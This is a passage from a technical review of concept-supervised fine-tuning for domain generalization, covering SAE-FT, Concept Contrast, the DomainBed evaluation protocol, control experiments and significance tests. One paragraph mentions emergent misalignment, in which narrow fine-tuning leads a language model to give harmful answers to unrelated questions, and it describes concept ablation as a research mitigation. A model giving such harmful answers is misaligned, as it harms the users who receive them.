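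The strength of the penalty, λ, matters more than its type. Raising λ from 50 to 90 lowered SAE-FT's ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raised its average accuracy under distribution shift from 64.3% to 64.7%. The reported setting, 70, doesn't give the highest ImageNet accuracy. If the shifted test sets influenced the choice, SAE-FT's results are slightly too high.

Comparisons with other papers are even less precise. Suzuki and colleagues' results for DiVE average 64.7% on these four sets, so DiVE and SAE-FT are about equally robust. But plain fine-tuning averages 55.3% in their paper and 59.1% in Morelli and colleagues' paper, although both list the same figures for the original model. Because this baseline differs by almost four points between the papers, differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little.

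SAE-FT also depends heavily on the SAE's size and the number of features kept per image. Keeping 32 features per image instead of 16 reduced the average under shift to 60.7%. Keeping eight, or halving or doubling the total number of features, reduced it to about 62%. Morelli and colleagues didn't adjust the penalty weights for these versions, so better tuning might recover some of the loss. All four versions did worse than the L2 penalty, even though their features might be just as interpretable.

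The best evidence that SAE-FT outperforms the L2 penalty comes from iWildCam, where the original model is weak and has to change a lot. At new camera locations, SAE-FT scored 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the L2 penalty and 35.6 for plain fine-tuning. This fits the idea that L2 keeps the model too close to a poor starting point, while SAE-FT lets it strengthen useful features. But SAE-FT's standard deviation at those locations was 1.6 points, and the two penalties tied at 42.8% on FMoW's satellite images.

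The two penalties also tied, at 87.8% average accuracy, when Morelli and colleagues used the ImageNet models to classify four other datasets by class name. The original model averaged 86.7% and plain fine-tuning 83.1%. Both penalties act only on the final representation. Mukhoti and colleagues had found that approach ineffective against concept forgetting, and their own method, LDIFS, penalizes changes at several layers. The two results may be compatible, because the four datasets mostly show everyday objects, while Mukhoti and colleagues also tested satellite images, traffic signs and house numbers.

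So far, interpretable features have added little accuracy to SAE-FT, but they may be more useful for inspecting what fine-tuning changed. For one photograph, the original model's strongest feature was associated with schooners and its second strongest with pirate ships. SAE-FT reversed their order and corrected the prediction from schooner to pirate ship. An L2 penalty limits the size of such a change but doesn't control which features change.

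### Whether the features still mean the same thing

This kind of inspection assumes that the "pirate ship" feature still detects pirate ships after fine-tuning. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes probes as measurements that don't affect the model, and recommends blocking their gradients from reaching it. SAE-FT instead lets the gradient of the penalty pass through the frozen SAE and change the image network.

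Freezing the SAE fixes how it maps representations to concepts, but fine-tuning can still change which images produce a given representation. Suppose the "ladder" feature is active on most training photographs of fire trucks. If a stronger "ladder" feature helps identify the class, cross-entropy favours increasing it on these photographs, and SAE-FT allows the increase without penalty. The network could achieve this by detecting ladders better, or by detecting flashing lights and adding the result to the ladder direction. The SAE's "ladder" activation would rise in both cases. This is a form of the leakage problem found in concept bottleneck models.

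Morelli and colleagues show that the active features in SAE-FT point more towards the text embedding of the correct class. The average cosine similarity, weighted by activation, is 0.058 for the original model, 0.071 with the L2 penalty and 0.086 with SAE-FT. They interpret the increase as greater weight on relevant concepts, but the similarity would also rise if the "ladder" feature had partly become a fire-truck detector.

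The new-feature penalty helps somewhat by discouraging the "ladder" feature from activating on training photographs where it was previously inactive. But the penalty applies only to training images, so nothing directly prevents the feature from changing its meaning on sketches.

The high feature overlap is weak evidence that the features kept their meanings, because Morelli and colleagues measured it with the same SAE they used in training. Classifying other datasets by class name is a more independent check, since it uses CLIP's original text vectors instead of the SAE. The results suggest that images of broad object categories still match the text vectors for their names. This check doesn't test features such as ladders, and the L2 penalty did equally well on it.

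A direct test would use new images that people have labelled for ladders. Researchers could compare the SAE feature's precision and recall before and after fine-tuning, and fit a new linear probe to the fine-tuned representations. If the probe finds ladders and the SAE feature doesn't, the concept has probably moved to a different direction in the representations, but if neither finds them, the model has probably lost it. A simple probe is reasonable because *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evidence that SAE features don't consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting concepts.

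*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe on a language model can score well by memorizing individual words, so researchers also test it on random labels. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the concept, so researchers also test the effect of removing the concept's direction.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025, builds such a removal into training. Researchers identify a unit vector $v$ for an unwanted concept and, during fine-tuning, replace each activation $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$, so the model can't use that direction to lower its loss. The method suppresses unwanted concepts instead of preserving existing ones, and it isn't contrastive. Casademunt and colleagues applied it to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task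 leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They reported about a tenfold reduction in such answers without worse performance on the training task. The method gives concepts a clearer role than SAE-FT does, because the researcher chooses what the model should not learn. But it depends on the direction keeping its meaning, since a model could learn to represent the same concept in a direction that the projection leaves intact.

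## Testing whether the gain is real

Many reported gains from concept supervision are only one or two percentage points. Extra tuning, lucky random seeds, or a change to the training images could produce a gain that small. Careful evaluation guards against tuning and luck. To show that the concepts caused the gain, researchers also need control experiments that remove the concepts and keep the rest of the method.

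### The evaluation procedure

The procedure has four steps, which largely follow DomainBed:

1. Tune ERM as hard as the new method, with the same backbone, the same augmentation and the same number of trials.
2. Choose the settings and the checkpoint without using any data from the target domain.
3. Repeat everything with new random seeds, including the search for settings, and report the spread.
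4. Hold out each domain in turn and report the accuracy on every one as well as the average.

For the 2021 version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 networks to compare fourteen algorithms on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain, and searched separately for each algorithm even when the algorithms shared a setting, such as the learning rate. Running more than 20 trials did not significantly improve results. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits.

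No algorithm tested in DomainBed beat the tuned ERM baseline by more than one point on average, and some earlier gains disappeared under the common protocol. RSC, which during training hides the features a network relies on most, had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS but reached only 85.2% in DomainBed, slightly below ERM's 85.5%. On Office-Home, ERM's 66.5% was a point higher than the best earlier result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found. They claim only that these algorithms didn't substantially beat ERM in this setting, not that no algorithm can.

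The study also shows how much results can change when the same researchers repeat a comparison. In the first version, from July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported an average accuracy of 66.8% for the alignment method MMD. In the 2021 version it was 63.3%, mainly because accuracy on DomainNet fell from 39.4% to 23.4%. The lower DomainNet figure has a standard error of 9.5 points, so the three repetitions must have differed greatly. Liu and colleagues use this lower figure in their comparison, so MMD looks much worse than it would with the first version's result.

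Results for single domains are less stable than averages. ERM's average accuracy on PACS was almost the same in both versions, at 85.7% and 85.5%, but its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 84.7% on paintings and rose from 78.0% to 80.8% on cartoons. The code may have changed between the versions, but accuracy in one domain can differ by three points without a new method. Concept Contrast's gain on sketches is about that large, though it is more credible than a single result because it appeared with both SelfReg and CondCAD. Readers can check this only if the paper reports every domain.

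### Choosing a model without target data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a model. Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of the images from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the held-out domains, and retrains on all the training domains. The oracle picks the model using labelled images from the test domain. This indicates how much a better selection rule might improve accuracy, but it isn't a valid way to evaluate a method.

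The table gives ERM's accuracy with each rule. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and the relationship between colour and label changes from one domain to another.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST | PACS | Terra Incognita | Average of all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.5 | 85.5 | 46.1 | 66.6 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7 | 83.0 | 41.4 | 63.2 |
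| Oracle | 57.8 | 86.7 | 53.0 | 68.7 |

On Terra Incognita, using target images to choose the model adds 6.9 points to ERM, while Concept Contrast adds 2.4 points to SelfReg. A researcher who let target images influence model selection for a new method, but not for its baseline, could therefore produce a larger gain than the concepts do.

Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles the real task more closely, yet it did worse on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that this doesn't make the right choice training-domain validation, which assumes that the test images resemble the training images. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often do poorly on the test domain, and suggests that spurious correlations in the validation images are the cause. For example, if the cows in both the training and validation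 images stand on grass, validation will favour a network that recognizes grass.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider an algorithm incomplete without a selection rule, because every such rule relies on an assumption about the unseen domain. This matters for concept methods, which often add settings to tune, such as the number of groups or the strength of a penalty.

### Test styles that appear in the pretraining data

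Even if researchers keep the target images out of fine-tuning and model selection, the backbone may have learned from similar images in pretraining, as CLIP did with sketches.

The test sets also contain images of the wrong kind. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 1,000 images from each of twelve ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. In several sets, at least 5% of the images belonged to the opposite category, such as photographs in a set of drawings. The problem was worst in ImageNet-R and in DomainNet's real, clipart, painting and infographic domains.

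These stray images inflate the score of a network that can't recognize drawings. Cleaning the rendition test sets lowered the score of a CLIP model trained only on photographs by about four points, but it lowered the score of a model trained on a random sample of web images by only one.

A comparison can still be fair despite contamination if both methods start from the same CLIP model, because they have the same advantage. But a method can score well on sketches by preserving what CLIP already learned from sketches, which is useful and is the purpose of SAE-FT. A gain achieved this way doesn't show that concepts learned from photographs carry over to a new style.

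A cleaner test would use a model trained only on photographs and the cleaned test sets, both of which Mayilvahanan and colleagues have released. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead tries to remove selected knowledge from CLIP before testing it, and concludes that data the model has never seen may require different fine-tuning methods. Researchers could also choose target domains that are rare on the web. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest medical images from different hospitals, which would also be closer to a real use than classifying cartoons.

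### Controls that isolate the concept

A gain can survive all these precautions and still come from a part of the method that has nothing to do with concepts. Five controls separate the possible causes:

- Random or shuffled concepts keep the number and size of the groups but destroy their meaning. If they work equally well, the meaning of the concepts doesn't matter.
- A random or learned projection to the same number of dimensions tests whether the gain comes from comparing shorter vectors, which leaves the backbone more freedom.
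- Training on the same altered images without concepts tests whether augmentation explains the gain.
- Spending the same annotation effort on ordinary labels tests whether concept labels are worth their cost.
- An L2 penalty in place of a concept penalty tests whether it is enough to keep the representation close to its starting point.

The table shows which of these controls appear in the main experiments on the three methods.

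| Control | Concept Contrast | TIDE | SAE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled concepts | For neuron coverage, but not accuracy | No | No |
| Projection of equal size | No | No | Partly, with 16 fixed PCA directions |
| Same augmentations without concepts | Not needed, as it adds none | No | Not needed, as it adds none |
| Same effort spent on ordinary labels | Partly, since CondCAD also uses class and domain labels | No | Not needed, as it uses no concept labels |
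| L2 penalty | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes |

SAE-FT has the most informative controls, and they are also the reason to doubt that its concepts add much accuracy on ImageNet. Morelli and colleagues report that, compared with the L2 penalty, SAE-FT is 0.3 points better on ImageNet Sketch and 0.2 better on ImageNet-A, equal on ImageNetV2, and 0.1 worse on ImageNet-R. Without the L2 comparison, readers might have attributed the whole improvement over plain fine-tuning to interpretable features.

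The result of a missing control is hard to predict. When Lyou and colleagues replaced text anchors with random ones, accuracy fell slightly on PACS but steeply on DomainNet. In Concept Contrast, random groups might likewise do almost as well as real ones on PACS but much worse on a dataset with more classes. TIDE most urgently needs a control for augmentation, because Agarwal and colleagues apparently introduced the altered images together with the contrastive loss.

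Researchers can easily overlook the annotation control because benchmark labels are free to them. Recording 312 attributes for each of 100 bird photographs takes 31,200 judgments. The same effort might label thousands more photographs by species, or it might go toward collecting and labeling examples from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a few cartoons. Experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues support this, since a small number of renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than a much larger number of photographs did.

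### A worked example: Concept Contrast with CLIP

With CLIP's ResNet-50 backbone, CondCAD reaches 90.0 ± 0.6% on PACS, and adding Concept Contrast raises this to 90.8 ± 0.4%. How convincing the gain is depends on what "±" means, which Liu and colleagues don't define alongside these results. It most likely means the standard error of the mean, because they average over three seeds and build on DomainBed's code, and DomainBed uses "±" for the standard error of the mean over three repetitions.

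The standard error of a difference between two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The gain in units of this combined error is

$$
\frac{90.8 - 90.0}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2}} = \frac{0.8}{0.72} \approx 1.1 .
$$

With three runs per method, the difference in means must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level in a t-test. If Concept Contrast had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would occur about one time in three.

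If "±" instead means the standard deviation between runs, dividing each value by √3 gives the standard error. The ratio then rises to 1.9 and the probability falls to about 13%, which is still not significant. Under the more likely reading, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 points would require about 20 runs of each method.

The same calculation gives the following ratios for all eight combinations of backbone and dataset, with "±" as the standard error.

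| Dataset | Gain, ResNet-50 | Gain ÷ combined error | Gain, ViT-B/32 | Gain ÷ combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Office-Home | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| DomainNet | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

No single gain is significant, but all eight are positive. A sign test measures how surprising that is. If Concept Contrast made no difference, each comparison would be equally likely to come out positive or negative, and the probability of eight positive results would be

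$$
\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \tfrac{1}{256} \approx 0.004 ,
$$

or 0.008 if eight negative results would have been equally surprising. On its face, this is strong evidence that the method helps.

But the test assumes that the eight comparisons are independent. Four start from one pretrained network and four from another, and both networks are tested on the same four datasets. If a peculiarity of one network makes the grouping helpful, all four of that network's results could be positive for that reason. Counting only the four datasets as independent raises the probability of all-positive results by chance from 0.004 to 0.06, and counting only the two networks as independent raises it to 0.25.

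Tuning also weakens the assumption that each comparison is a fair coin toss. Liu and colleagues searched over K and λ for Concept Contrast but kept the default settings for CondCAD. If the extra settings only add random variation and the researcher keeps the better of two versions, that version beats a single baseline run with probability 2/3, because each of the three runs is equally likely to be the best. The probability of eight wins out of eight is then (2/3)⁸, or about 0.04. The search probably helped less than this if they chose the settings on training-domain images, which only partly predict accuracy on the target.

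The evidence that Concept Contrast improves CondCAD is stronger than the evidence that it improves on leaving CLIP's representations unchanged. Concept Contrast beats a linear classifier on the frozen network in seven of eight comparisons. The exception is DomainNet with CLIP's ResNet-50, where the linear classifier reaches 47.7% and Concept Contrast 47.5%. The probability of at least seven wins by chance is 9/256, or 0.035, which doubles to 0.07 in a two-sided test.

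The same calculation applies to SAE-FT's 3.4-point lead over the L2 penalty at new iWildCam locations. Morelli and colleagues do define "±" as the standard deviation over three runs, but they give it only for SAE-FT (1.6 points). If L2 also had three runs and varied as much, the lead would be 2.6 times the combined standard error of 1.3 points, just short of significance. This ratio is better evidence than any in the table, but it comes from one dataset.

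### Measures that need no target labels

People often have to judge a network before anyone has labelled images from the new domain. One option is to use domain adaptation theory, which bounds the error on the target domain by the error on the source domain plus a measure of the distance between the two. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate that distance. But Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found that the theory doesn't tightly explain how well networks trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) generalize.

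Other measures use the network's confidence. ATC chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source images above it equals the network's accuracy on the source. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target images above the same threshold. For example, if a network is 90% accurate on photos, ATC sets the threshold so that 90% of the photos exceed it. If 60% of the sketches exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy on sketches is 60%. This works only if the network becomes less confident when it makes more mistakes.

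*Inside-Out* compares such measures for vision transformers trained on one PACS domain and tested on another, giving twelve pairs of domains. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with accuracy on the unseen domain, averaged over the pairs. Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. RankMe estimates how many dimensions the representations effectively use. DDB-out is the study's own measure of the network's inner workings.

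| Measure | Average rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDB-out | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy on the source domain | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Average confidence | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| ATC | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| RankMe | 0.39 | −0.45 | 0.82 |
| Sharpness | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.28 |

Accuracy on the source domain ranks the networks almost as well as the best measure and better than confidence or ATC. RankMe is especially relevant to Concept Contrast because it measures something close to the variety of representations that Liu and colleagues want to increase. It correlates positively with accuracy on photos, paintings and cartoons, but negatively (−0.27 to −0.45) for all three pairs with sketches as the target. Concept Contrast gained most on sketches, so greater variety alone is a poor explanation for that gain.

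The high correlations at the top of the table exaggerate how useful these measures would be for comparing concept methods. The networks in *Inside-Out* range from those without pretraining, which average 20% on unseen PACS domains, to CLIP models, which average about 69%. Ranking such different networks is much easier than detecting a one-point gain. Even source accuracy can mislead among the better networks. Those pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, average 96.6% on the source domain and 67.7% on unseen ones, while those from OpenAI's CLIP average 92.1% and 69.5%.

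Choosing among checkpoints of a single training run is also harder. In the activation-coverage experiments, both validation accuracy and coverage ranked a ResNet-50's checkpoints only moderately well.

A measure is even less reliable when the training loss affects it directly, as with neuron coverage in Concept Contrast and feature overlap in SAE-FT. Label-free measures are reasonable for shortlisting candidate models or warning that a network may be failing, but they can't establish a gain of one or two points.

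With a modest number of target labels kept for the final test, a researcher can detect a small difference in accuracy. Suppose two networks have nearly the same accuracy, and on 5% of the images one is right and the other is wrong. With 2,000 labelled images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.05/2,000), or 0.5 percentage points, so a difference of one point would be just detectable. This standard error accounts only for the choice of test images, so the researcher would still need several training runs to find out whether the method produces the difference consistently.
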